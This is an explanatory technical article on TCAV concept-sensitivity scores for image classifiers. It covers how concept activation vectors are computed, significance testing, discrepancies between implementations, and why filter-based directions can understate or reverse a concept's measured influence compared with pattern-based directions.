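# TCAV scores: measuring a neural network's sensitivity to a concept, and whether the scores miss influential features

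## What does it mean for a network to be sensitive to a concept?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how much a trained neural network's output depends on a concept that people can name. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), mainly for image classifiers. In their running example, a person wants to know whether stripes matter when a network labels a photograph "zebra". The method doesn't require retraining the network, but it does require some example pictures of the concept (Kim and colleagues sometimes managed with 30) and access to the numbers inside the network.

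### Layers, logits and gradients

An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, the colour values of its pixels, and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums (a common one turns negative sums into zero), and hands the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights. The numbers that a layer produces for a photograph are called its activations. They can be treated as a vector, so a layer with 1,000 activations places each photograph at a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. The network finally computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit.

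One can split such a network at any layer. The layers up to that point turn a photograph into activations, and the remaining layers turn those activations into a zebra logit. TCAV measures how the logit responds when the activations shift in some direction.

The gradient measures this as a list of slopes, one for each input number. Each slope is the rate at which the logit changes as that number increases and the others stay fixed. Researchers first applied gradients to pixels, producing saliency maps that are bright wherever a small change in a pixel would change the logit sharply. *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes the idea as mathematically clean but the raw maps as noisy, matching only roughly the regions a person would pick out.

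A saliency map shows which part of an image affects the network's output, but the viewer has to interpret which feature of that part is responsible. If the map for a zebra photograph highlights the animal's flank, the network could be responding to the stripes, the contrast of black against white, the texture of the coat or part of a horse-like outline. This is a bigger problem than noise, which can be smoothed. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) treats it as more fundamental than any doubt about the reliability of gradients, because what a person sees in the highlighted region may not be what drives the network there. A map also covers only one photograph, so a claim about zebras in general requires inspecting many maps by eye.

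Kim and colleagues tested whether saliency maps show people what a network relies on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each printed with a caption that was sometimes the right word and sometimes a random one. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, which showed roughly whether each network relied on the image or the caption. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps from two of these networks and rated how much the image and the caption mattered. The workers reached the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and they were very confident about equally often when right and when wrong. The test covered only two saliency techniques, so it does not show that every pixel-based method fails. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) still start from the difficulty of linking pixel importance to meaningful concepts, which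 they address by drawing a separate map for each concept.

### A concept as a direction

In TCAV, the user first picks a concept, such as stripes. The user then collects a concept set (photographs of striped things, which need not include any zebras) and a reference set (random photographs), and runs both through the network up to the chosen layer. This gives two clouds of points in activation space, which a linear classifier then separates. The classifier multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and classifies the photograph as striped if the total is above zero. The boundary between the two classes is a flat surface, and the weights form a vector perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped side.

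That arrow, scaled to length one, is the concept activation vector, or CAV. Moving a zebra photograph's activations a short distance along it should make the network's internal representation of the photograph slightly more stripy.

### Encoded, sensitive, influential

Whether a network "uses stripes" is a loose question, and people answer it with three quite different measurements.

A layer *encodes* stripes if a classifier can read them out of its activations, which is tested by the accuracy of a linear classifier on pictures it did not train on. The zebra logit is *sensitive* to stripes if it changes when the activations move a tiny step along the CAV. Stripes have *influence* if the output would change when somebody added stripes to the animal, removed them or altered them. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes encoding from use and counts sensitivity as use. That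 is reasonable for most purposes, but testing whether sensitivity scores miss influential features requires a definition of use that can be checked without relying on sensitivity.

Encoding is the easiest of these properties to find, but it is the weakest evidence that a network uses a concept. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and fed them to untrained networks. A linear classifier could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights. That network had learned no task, so it could not have learned to use colour for one. When networks were trained on a single feature, the other two became harder to read out, but accuracy stayed above chance.

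A network can encode one feature more clearly than another but rely on it less. Standard image networks tend to rely more on texture than shape in their decisions, yet *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that a classifier applied to AlexNet's convolutional layers recovered shape more accurately (77.9%) than texture (65.6%).

A skin-cancer classifier illustrates how a trained network can encode a concept without using it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network on photographs of skin lesions, none of which contained a certain artefact, a synthetic microscope lens. They then inserted the lens into some of the melanoma pictures in the data they used to audit the network. The early layers encoded the lens, as expected for something visible in the pixels, but the encoding faded in later layers. Their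 measure, which divides the variation in a layer among a set of candidate concepts, attributed under 1% to the lens in the last two layers. A linear probe (a classifier used only to test what a layer encodes) did worse. Its importance score for the lens rose as the lens coincided more closely with melanoma in the audit data, even though the network had not changed. We can only infer that the network did not use the lens, from its training history and this division of variance, and a network can react to an object that was absent from its training data. The case is still a good one because the lens had no chance to become a learned cue for melanoma.

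### What a gradient adds

Sensitivity goes a step beyond encoding because it involves the part of the network after the cut. Write $a$ for the activations of one photograph, $h$ for the function that turns activations into the zebra logit, and $v$ for the CAV. The conceptual sensitivity is

$$S = \nabla h(a) \cdot v,$$

the gradient of the logit projected onto the concept's direction. If a step of length 0.01 along the CAV lifts the zebra logit from 8.00 to 8.03, then $S$ is about 3. If the logit falls, $S$ is negative. Each photograph has its own $S$, and the TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is above zero.

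*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a network, small enough to check by hand, with an activation that encodes a sum but has no effect on the output. The network takes three whole numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its middle layer holds three activations, $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$, and its output copies $i+j+k$ and multiplies the other two by zero. A probe can read $i+j$ perfectly from the first activation. But the gradient of the output with respect to the three activations is $(0, 1, 0)$, so the sensitivity along the first activation is exactly zero. This is correct, because changing that activation alone never changes the output.

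However, changing $i$ in the *input* does change the output, because the activation that the output copies also depends on $i$. So the sum $i+j$ has no effect at one place in the network but matters a great deal to the network as a whole. A claim about influence therefore has to specify what was changed, and whether it was changed in the input or in the activations of a particular layer.

### Why sensitivity is not yet influence

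A sensitivity is a slope at a point, so it can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change, such as removing the stripes from a zebra. This problem has long been known and also arises outside neural networks. *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks* (2013) studies models in which one probability is a linear or hyperbolic function of another. Near the bend of a hyperbola, the slope can be small at the current value and steep a short distance away, so a larger change may have a large effect even when the sensitivity is small. In text classification, *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) makes the related point that scores built from squared gradients describe how the output reacts locally and have no direct relation to the amount of evidence for the class.

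Influence is closer to what people want to know, but it is harder to measure. Measuring it requires a version of the photograph in which only the concept differs, and a decision about what counts as a change in the output. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) uses accuracy. When the grass was transformed, one network's accuracy fell by 25% on "croquet ball" pictures and did not change on "collie" pictures. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, count switched decisions. They take pictures that the network does not already assign to a given class, add a signal such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, and compute the share that the network then assigns to that class. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*,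 generate images in which one clinical feature varies. They note that the result is the effect of that feature only if the edit changes it and little else.

### Misses and false alarms

Treating influence as separate from the method's result lets us define the two possible errors exactly. A *miss* is an influential concept that the method classifies as unimportant, and a *false alarm* is a concept without meaningful influence that the method classifies as important.

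The definitions refer to the network's output, whereas Rane and colleagues define a false positive by whether the layer's *representation* depends on the concept. By their definition, a method that flags the microscope lens in an early layer is correct, because that layer encodes the lens. But if the question is what drives the diagnosis, the same result is a false positive.

What counts as "meaningful" is also a choice. Adebayo and colleagues count a network as reliant on a signal if adding it switches the network's prediction for more than 85% of eligible pictures, and as normal if every signal they tested switches fewer than 10%. Many real networks would presumably fall in between, where it is not obvious what to report.

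Suppose that stripes get a low TCAV score for "zebra". The network may recognise zebras by their outline, in which case the score is right, or it may depend heavily on stripes, in which case the score is an undercount. Recomputing the score can't show which is true. Calling it an undercount requires a standard of influence that is independent of both TCAV and intuitions about zebras. That standard could come from edited pictures, edited activations, or a positive control, which is a network deliberately trained to depend on a known concept. The caption networks of Kim and colleagues were an early attempt at such a standard.

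### Where a miss can arise

TCAV can miss an influential concept, such as stripes, at any of four steps: finding the concept's direction, taking the gradient, counting the signs and applying the cutoff. An error at any of these steps can also lead TCAV to report a concept as influential when it isn't.

The CAV may not represent stripes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that linear classifiers often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. If most of the striped photographs show shirts, the CAV may point partly towards fabric, and stripes will then look unimportant if the zebra logit doesn't depend on fabric. A probe may also fail to find a good direction even though the activations affect the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) examines a network that counts shapes in simple images. In its middle layers,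 linear probes recovered little about the count from the activations at a shape's position. Yet copying those activations from an image with two shapes into the run for an image with one changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers the pattern reversed, with probes above 90% accuracy and no effect from copying. Copying moves everything stored at that position, not only the count, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the contents changed the answer, but it does show that poor probe accuracy is weak evidence of irrelevance.

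A photograph full of bold stripes may already have raised the zebra logit as high as stripes can raise it. In this state, called saturation, the gradient with respect to stripes is close to zero because more stripes would not raise the logit further, even though removing them could lower it sharply.

The TCAV score depends on the sign of each sensitivity but not its size. Suppose a step towards stripes raises the zebra logit steeply in 40 of 100 zebra photographs and lowers it very slightly in the other 60. The score is then 0.40. By the usual reading, in which 0.5 is neutral, stripes are a slightly negative factor for zebras, although the average sensitivity is strongly positive.

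Even random images produce a CAV, and therefore a score. To filter out meaningless scores, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a different reference set. They keep the concept only if a statistical test shows that its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test can exclude an influential concept if its scores vary widely between runs or stay close to 0.5.

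## How is a TCAV score computed?

Computing a TCAV score requires three sets of pictures. The first step finds the CAV using only the concept set and the reference set, and the second measures how the zebra logit responds to the CAV using only a third set, of zebra photographs.

### From pictures to a direction

*TCAV Image*, a tutorial for Facebook's interpretability library Captum, uses 120 striped pictures, 120 random pictures and 50 pictures of zebras. It tests GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet.

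GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, so its layers compute the same features at every position of a grid laid over the picture. A layer's activations therefore form a block with a width, a height and one slice per feature, and Kim and colleagues flatten this block into one vector. A 14-by-14 grid with 512 features would give a vector of 100,352 numbers.

The linear classifier has weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and it usually misclassifies some of the pictures. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) puts the typical accuracy at 80–95%. To get the CAV, TCAV drops $b$, which affects the boundary's position but not its direction, and divides $w$ by its length. For example, weights of $(3, 4)$ have length 5, so the CAV is $(0.6, 0.8)$.

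With 240 training pictures and 100,352 activations per picture, a flat boundary can divide the pictures into almost any two groups, whether or not the pictures in each group have anything in common, so even random pictures produce a CAV.

### The two formulas

Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity of a single photograph as

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x) + \varepsilon v_C^l\big) - h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big)}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v_C^l .$$

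Here $x$ is the photograph, $C$ the concept, $k$ the class and $l$ the layer. The function $f_l$ is the network up to layer $l$, so $f_l(x)$ is the vector of activations. The function $h_{l,k}$ is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit for class $k$. The vector $v_C^l$ is the unit CAV, and $\varepsilon$ is the length of a step along it.

The fraction is the change in the logit per unit of step, and $S$ is the value the fraction approaches as the step shrinks towards zero. On the right, $\nabla h_{l,k}$ is the gradient, which has one slope per activation. The dot means multiplying each slope by the matching entry of the CAV and adding the products. Software uses the right-hand form because one backward pass through the network gives all the slopes for a photograph.

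The TCAV score is then

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{\big|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\}\big|}{|X_k|},$$

where $X_k$ is the set of photographs of class $k$ and the vertical bars count the members of a set.

According to Li's online textbook chapter *Detecting Concepts*, $S$ is positive if the gradient and the CAV are less than 90 degrees apart, and negative if they are more than 90 degrees apart. Kim and colleagues note that the score uses only this sign, and that a different metric could take the magnitude into account.

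The score also covers only photographs that belong to the class. Stripes might have their largest effect on other pictures, for instance by making the network more likely to classify a horse in a striped blanket as a zebra, and the score would not reflect this. Adebayo and colleagues measure reliance using pictures that the network does *not* already assign to the class, so their measure and a TCAV score can disagree without either being wrong.

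In an earlier version of the paper, *TCAV: Relative Concept Importance Testing with Linear Concept Activation Vectors*, Kim and colleagues added the whole CAV to the activations, ran the rest of the network, and measured the share of photographs for which the class probability rose. They admitted that this was a bit ad hoc, because the vector's length could depend on how the classifier had trained. The later score instead uses the derivative along a unit vector, which removes that dependence but describes only infinitesimal changes.

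### An example by hand

Suppose a layer has just two activations, and the logit is their product, $h = a_1 a_2$. The slope with respect to $a_1$ is $a_2$, and the slope with respect to $a_2$ is $a_1$, so the gradient is $(a_2, a_1)$. With the CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$, the sensitivity is $S = 0.6a_2 + 0.8a_1$. Four inputs give:

| Activations | Gradient | Sensitivity | Above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 | yes |
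| (−3, 1) | (1, −3) | 0.6 − 2.4 = −1.8 | no |
| (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0 | yes |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 | yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The average sensitivity, one candidate for a magnitude-based metric, is 0.65.

A small step confirms the first row. Moving 0.01 along the CAV changes the activations from $(1, 2)$ to $(1.006, 2.008)$ and raises the logit from 2 to about 2.02, or 2.0 per unit of step.

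The score can fall between 0 and 1 only because the gradient differs among the four inputs, since the CAV is the same for all of them. If the logit were a weighted sum of the activations, as it commonly is at the last layer before the logits, every input would have the same gradient and so the same sensitivity. The score would then be either 0 or 1, however weak the effect.

### Reading 1, 0.5 and 0

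A score of 1 means that a tiny step towards stripes raises the zebra logit for every zebra photograph in the set, though the increase may be small.

A score of 0.5 means that the logit rises for half of the photographs, and people usually treat it as neutral. Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) does so in *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a guide to running the method on a classifier of film reviews. The guide compares each score with the score for randomly chosen examples, which is usually near 0.5. It counts higher scores as a positive influence and lower ones as a negative influence. Sentences that mention "acting", "actor" or "actress" gave a score of about 0.91 for positive sentiment, which PAIR read as a strong positive effect. But the score shows only that the effect is widespread, since the logit rose for about 91% of the examples and each rise could be tiny.

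A score near 0 usually means that the concept lowers the logit for almost every image in the class. If stripes score 0.02 for the class "horse", a step towards stripes usually lowers the horse logit in almost all the horse photographs, which may be how the network keeps zebras out of the class. Someone who reports only the highest-scoring concepts would leave stripes out, even though TCAV detected their influence.

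Reversing the CAV shows the mistake. A CAV that points away from stripes flips the sign of every sensitivity, so "absence of stripes" would score about 0.98 for "horse" on the same network and photographs. The documentation for PyTorch Concepts' *torch_concepts.nn.functional.tcav_score* gives the better rule that scores far from 0.5 in either direction indicate relevance.

The formula counts only sensitivities strictly above zero, so a sensitivity of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one. For example, the output of the three-activation network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* does not depend on the first activation. A CAV along that activation has zero sensitivity for every input, so its TCAV score is 0, not 0.5. The score alone therefore cannot distinguish a concept that has no effect on the output from one that always lowers it. Reporting the average sensitivity next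 to the score separates the two cases, because the average is zero in the first and negative in the second. Exact zeros across a whole class are probably rare in large networks, where a CAV spreads over thousands of activations.

### Testing a score against chance

The significance test that Kim and colleagues apply to the scores of their retrained CAVs, typically 500, is a two-sided t-test. It checks whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain:

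$$t = \frac{\bar{q} - 0.5}{s/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the average score, $s$ the standard deviation of the scores and $n$ the number of runs. Ten runs with an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2 give $t \approx 4.7$. If the true average were 0.5, a value beyond 2.26 in either direction would turn up only 5% of the time, so the concept passes at the 5% level. An average of 0.2 would give $t \approx -4.7$ and pass just as easily, because the test is two-sided. The test therefore keeps concepts that consistently lower the output, even if readers later ignore them.

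Someone who tests many concepts will see a few pass by chance, so Kim and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten tests, the significance threshold for each concept drops from 5% to 0.5%.

A common variant compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs, each trained to separate one random set from another. Li recommends at least 10 reference sets. In an example from the official code repository, which uses 10 random sets of 50 images, the scores for "zebra" were significant at the 5% level for stripes and zigzags but not for dots. *Components and Features*, part of the documentation for PAIR's model-inspection tool LIT, describes comparing 15 concept CAVs with 15 random ones, also at the 5% level. Nicolson and colleagues use 30 CAVs, a stricter level of 1%, and Welch's t-test, which does not assume equal variance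 in the two groups.

The early version of the TCAV paper already contained this comparison with random CAVs, using 50 to 100 CAVs per concept. The comparison filtered out a lace-like texture that had scored high for "zebra".

The average score of random CAVs should be close to 0.5, because swapping the two random sets reverses the CAV, which turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1, and both assignments are equally likely. Individual random CAVs can still score far from 0.5, because one direction may happen to line up with what most zebra photographs have in common. Kim and colleagues often saw high scores from random sets. The comparison with random CAVs takes this spread into account, unlike the test against 0.5.

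Both versions usually keep the same concept set, so neither can reveal a bias shared by all the striped pictures, such as fabric if they all show shirts.

### Relative CAVs

The reference set can also contain pictures of another concept instead of random photographs. A classifier that separates two concepts, $C$ and $D$, such as brown hair and black hair, gives a *relative* CAV, which points from $D$ towards $C$. Kim and colleagues introduced relative CAVs because CAVs for related concepts often point in similar directions, so separate scores would hardly distinguish the concepts. With more than two concepts, the pictures of all the others can serve as the reference set. For example, the reference set for stripes can contain pictures of zigzags and dots.

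In its guide, PAIR took reviews containing the word "actor", made copies with "actress" in its place, and trained a CAV to separate the two sets. The sets differ in little else that the CAV could pick up. The resulting concept was not significant, so PAIR concluded that the classifier does not seem sensitive to the choice of word.

This conclusion applies only to the difference between the words. If "actor" and "actress" both raised the positive-sentiment logit by the same large amount, the relative score would not reveal that shared effect. The broader concept built from "acting", "actor" and "actress" had a strong score in the same classifier. A low or insignificant relative score therefore does not show that either concept is unimportant.

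### Where the software departs from the formula

The formula differentiates the class logit, but according to PyTorch Concepts, Kim and colleagues' official code differentiates the softmax cross-entropy loss for the target class. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the class. It falls as the probability rises, so the code counts the photographs for which a step towards the concept lowers the loss.

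This is more than a change of sign. The probability of "zebra" depends on the logits of all the classes, because the softmax function turns each logit into a share of a total. If $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, then

$$\nabla \log p_k = (1 - p_k)\,(\nabla h_k - \bar{g}),$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average gradient of the other classes' logits, weighted by their probabilities. The factor $1 - p_k$ is positive and cannot change the sign. The second factor can. Under the loss version, a concept gets a positive sensitivity only if it raises the zebra logit *more than it raises the logits of the rivals*.

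Suppose the concept is "four legs", "horse" is the only other class with a significant probability, and moving towards "four legs" raises the zebra logit at a rate of 1 and the horse logit at a rate of 2. The logit version gives a sensitivity of 1, which is positive. If the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to "zebra", the loss version gives $0.3 \times (1 - 2) = -0.3$. If the sensitivities had these signs for every zebra photograph, the TCAV score would be 1 by the published formula and 0 by the official code.

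Both versions are valid. The logit version measures evidence for "zebra" without regard to other classes, and the loss version measures whether the concept makes "zebra" more likely. The loss version is closer to the network's decision, since the network can still choose another class if that class's logit rises faster than zebra's. Scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable, so a reported score is hard to interpret if the version isn't given.

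The sign is also easy to get wrong when people adapt the code. *Gradient of activation arrays*, a PyTorch forum post, quotes the original function, which counts products *below* zero because its gradient points towards lower probability. The port *tcav pytorch* uses the gradient of the logit, which points towards higher values, but still counts products below zero. It would turn the 0.75 of the hand-worked example into 0.25, and every concept that supports a class would appear to oppose it. Testing an obvious case, such as stripes and zebras, would expose the error.

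Other libraries stay closer to the formula. Xplique, from the French research programme DEEL, differentiates the logit and counts positive values. Captum by default differentiates whichever output the user's model returns, and it reports a magnitude alongside the share of positive signs. The documentation defines this magnitude as a ratio, but the code computes the plain average of the sensitivities. The code also doesn't scale the classifier's weights to length one. This cannot affect the signs, but a large magnitude may only reflect large weights. In Captum's zebra tutorial, stripes scored 1.0 in one layer against each of two random sets, while the magnitude was 2.20 with one set and 1.08 with the other. The tutorial also replaces the plain gradient with integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path, so its results are not exactly the original TCAV score.

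The tutorial's significance test has a subtler problem. Each of its classifiers separates stripes from one random set and yields two opposite CAVs, one for each side, so if stripes score 0.98, the random set scores 0.02. The test compares the two groups of scores as if they were independent, but each random-set score is 1 minus the stripes' score from the same classifier. The difference between the averages is therefore twice the distance from the stripes' average to 0.5, and the $t$ value is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as the original test against 0.5 would give for the same runs. This hardly matters for stripes and zebras, but a borderline concept could pass because of it.

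LIT also makes the significance test easier to pass. When users supply too few examples for a relative CAV, the tool tries several subset sizes and returns one with a significant result. Each additional attempt adds another chance of a false positive, so the nominal 5% error rate no longer holds unless the tool corrects for the number of attempts.

### What the first paper found

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two ImageNet networks, GoogLeNet and its successor Inception V3. Many results matched common sense, such as the relevance of red to "fire engine" and of stripes to "zebra". But the concept "female" was also relevant to "apron", and a concept for one ethnic group was relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither gender nor ethnicity was among the training labels.

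The early version, which used the full-step score, reported some odder cases. Red was important for "cucumber", probably because many cucumber photographs also contained tomatoes or other red vegetables. Babies were important for "school bus", and some of the school bus pictures included young children. Arms were important for "dumbbell", which agreed with earlier researchers' finding that the dumbbell images they generated from such a network had an arm attached.

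These results are good evidence that TCAV can find associations worth investigating, but much weaker evidence about whether it misses influential concepts. Kim and colleagues had no independent list of the concepts the ImageNet networks relied on, so they would not have noticed if a concept's score was wrongly low. They could check for such misses only in the caption experiment, where they roughly knew what each network relied on.

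In the medical application, the scores could be partly checked against what doctors look for. The network graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (the most severe). For level 4, the scores were high for signs doctors use to diagnose that level and low for a sign they don't use.

A kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2 unexpectedly had a fairly high score for level 1 too. Kim and colleagues connected this with a known fault of the network, which often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor they consulted said she would want the network to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1. The score did point to two grades that the network confused, but it only loosely explains the error. A high score for level 1 means that the aneurysms push the output *towards* level 1, which by itself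 would be more likely to make the network grade level 2 eyes too low than level 1 eyes too high.

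## How does the choice of concept direction change the score?

A CAV comes from a linear classifier trained to tell striped pictures from random ones. The weights that best separate them don't necessarily point in the direction in which stripes move the activations. Haufe and colleagues drew this distinction for brain imaging in 2014, calling the separating weights a *filter* and the direction of movement a *pattern*. Most users have run TCAV with a filter, but it requires the pattern, because $S$ should measure how the logit changes as a photograph's activations move in the direction of stripes.

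### How a filter can reverse the score

Suppose a layer has two activations, $(s+n,\ n)$. Here $s$ is the concept, equal to 1 in striped pictures and 0 in plain ones, and $n$ is a distractor, say the brightness of the background. Take four pictures:

| Picture | $s$ | $n$ | Activations | $a_1 - a_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| striped | 1 | 4 | (5, 4) | 1 |
| plain | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
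| plain | 0 | 3 | (3, 3) | 0 |

The first activation alone can't separate the two kinds, since it equals 1 in both a striped picture and a plain one. Subtracting the second activation cancels the brightness and leaves $s$. The classifier therefore learns the filter $(1, -1)$ and makes no mistakes. The second activation contains no information about stripes, but the classifier gives it a large weight because it helps remove the brightness from the first.

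Adding stripes to a picture changes its activations by $(1, 0)$, which is the pattern. Suppose the logit is $a_1 + 2a_2$, so adding stripes raises it by 1 in every picture. The gradient is $(1, 2)$, so the pattern gives $S = +1$, which matches the actual change. The filter, scaled to length one, is $(0.71, -0.71)$ and gives $S = 0.71 - 1.41 \approx -0.71$. Because the logit is a weighted sum, each direction gives the same $S$ for every picture, so the TCAV score is 1 with the pattern and 0 with the filter.

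The sign changes because a step along the filter raises $s$ by 1.41 but also lowers $n$ by 0.71. The logit is $s + 3n$, so the darker background lowers it more than the added stripes raise it. Retraining against other reference sets of this kind would produce the same filter, so the wrong answer would pass a significance test.

It doesn't take an extreme distractor to do this. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical way to separate two groups, has weights

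$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_C - \mu_R),$$

where $\mu_C$ and $\mu_R$ are the average activations of the concept set and the reference set, and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary together within each set. The difference $\mu_C - \mu_R$ is the pattern, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ turns it away from directions in which the activations vary a lot. Give the distractor a variance of $\sigma^2$, and add independent noise of variance $\varepsilon^2$ to each activation. The weights are then proportional to

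$$(1, 0) - k\,(1, 1), \qquad k = \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2 + 2\sigma^2},$$

and the sensitivity is proportional to $1 - 3k$. Without a distractor, $k$ is zero and the filter equals the pattern. The sensitivity turns negative as soon as $\sigma^2$ exceeds $\varepsilon^2$, that is, once the shared distractor varies more than the independent noise.

### Computing a pattern

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, describe filters and patterns as two regressions that run in opposite directions. Put the activations of all the example pictures into a matrix $A$, one row per picture, and their labels (concept or not) into a column $t$. A filter predicts the labels from the activations. With ridge regression, one of several linear methods in use, it minimises

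$$\|t - Ah - \mathbf{1}b\|^2 + \lambda\|h\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the direction, $b$ a constant, $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones and $\lambda$ the penalty on large weights. A pattern predicts the activations from the labels, minimising

$$\|A - t h^\top - \mathbf{1}b^\top\|^2,$$

where $b$ now holds one constant per activation. The second problem splits into a separate regression for each activation, so no activation can serve to cancel the noise in another. Its solution is the covariance between the activations and the label, divided by the variance of the label. For a concept that is either present or absent, this reduces to the difference of means:

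$$h_{\text{pat}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} f_l(x) - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} f_l(x),$$

where $C$ is the concept set and $R$ the reference set. In the table above the striped pictures average $(3, 2)$ and the plain ones $(2, 2)$, and the difference is $(1, 0)$, as it should be.

Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, arrived at nearly the same formula while looking for speed. FastCAV subtracts the average of *all* the pictures from the average of the concept pictures:

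$$v \propto \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C} \big(f_l(x) - \mu_{C \cup R}\big).$$

It needs no training, and on large image networks it was 46 times as fast on average as a support vector machine (SVM), the linear classifier that people most often use for CAVs. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of concept directions, compared FastCAV, pattern-CAVs and the plain difference of means, and found cosine similarities above 0.99 in every experiment. (The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.) Its derivation assumes that the two sets are equally large. For the direction alone this isn't necessary, because

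$$\mu_C - \mu_{C \cup R} = \frac{|R|}{|C| + |R|}\,(\mu_C - \mu_R).$$

The fraction is positive whatever the sizes, so the two vectors always point in the same direction and give the same TCAV score. A comparison of FastCAV with SVMs is therefore also a comparison of patterns with filters.

### Filters depend on the units of the activations

Pahde and colleagues also prove that multiplying one activation by $\gamma$ multiplies its entry in the pattern by $\gamma$ but divides its entry in a filter from unpenalised logistic regression by $\gamma$.

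The scale of an activation inside a network is largely arbitrary, because multiplying the activation by 10 and dividing the later weights applied to it by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Rescaling the second activation of the example this way makes the activations $(s+n,\ 10n)$, the logit $a_1 + 0.2a_2$, and the gradient $(1, 0.2)$. The filter that recovers $s$ is now $(1, -0.1)$, and its product with the gradient is $1 - 0.02 = 0.98$. The filter's TCAV score therefore rises from 0 to 1, although the network still computes the same function of the picture. The pattern is still $(1, 0)$, and its product with the gradient is still $+1$.

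Rescaling the activations to a common range before training the classifier should help, but people often skip this step. When Pahde and colleagues tried it, the filters came closer to the true concept directions, though not as close as the patterns.

### A test with known dependence

To test whether this matters in trained networks, Pahde and colleagues needed networks that were already known to depend on particular concepts. They used FunnyBirds, which generates cartoon birds from parts, to make ten classes with 500 training pictures each. Each class had one defining part, such as a yellow beak of a particular shape or a red wing, and the generator chose all the other parts at random for every picture. Because the pictures contained no other usable clue, a network that recognised the classes had to rely on the defining parts.

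For each class they then computed the TCAV score of its defining part and reported $|\text{TCAV} - 0.5|$, which is at most 0.5. In the last convolutional layers of VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, two common image networks, the patterns averaged the full 0.5. Four kinds of filter (SVM, logistic, ridge and lasso, a regression that favours sparse weights) all scored lower, so they understated a dependence that existed by design. Most of the filters classified over 90% of unseen pictures correctly, so poor classification doesn't explain the lower scores. Maps of the sensitivity at each position showed that the cause was noise. In some VGG16 pictures the wing itself had a positive sensitivity, but noise from the rest of the picture outweighed it and made the total negative.

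The measure can overstate how well filters perform because it counts a score of 0 as highly as a score of 1. It would have rated the reversed score in the two-activation example as perfect, and it may have missed some of the filters' errors in FunnyBirds for the same reason.

On a third network, ResNet18, every method reached the maximum. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity maps, which were positive across the whole picture and not only at the part. A simpler reason may be that a standard ResNet18 averages the output of its last block over all positions and then takes a weighted sum to get each logit. If the CAVs came from that output, each could only score 0 or 1. Even a random direction would then have reached the maximum of 0.5, and the ResNet18 result would be weak evidence about filters or patterns.

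The same researchers also tested whether patterns or SVM filters came closer to the true concept direction. They printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of 25,331 skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the pictures in one age group of a collection of 12,611 hand X-rays. For each picture, they defined the true direction as the change in activations when they inserted the timestamp or raised the brightness. Patterns were closer to this direction than filters in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, on these two collections and on FunnyBirds, and the trend held for six other convolutional architectures. Filters were better at telling the two groups of pictures apart. The change in activations is a reasonable reference because TCAV users want to know the effect of adding a concept to a picture, although it arguably resembles a pattern by construction.

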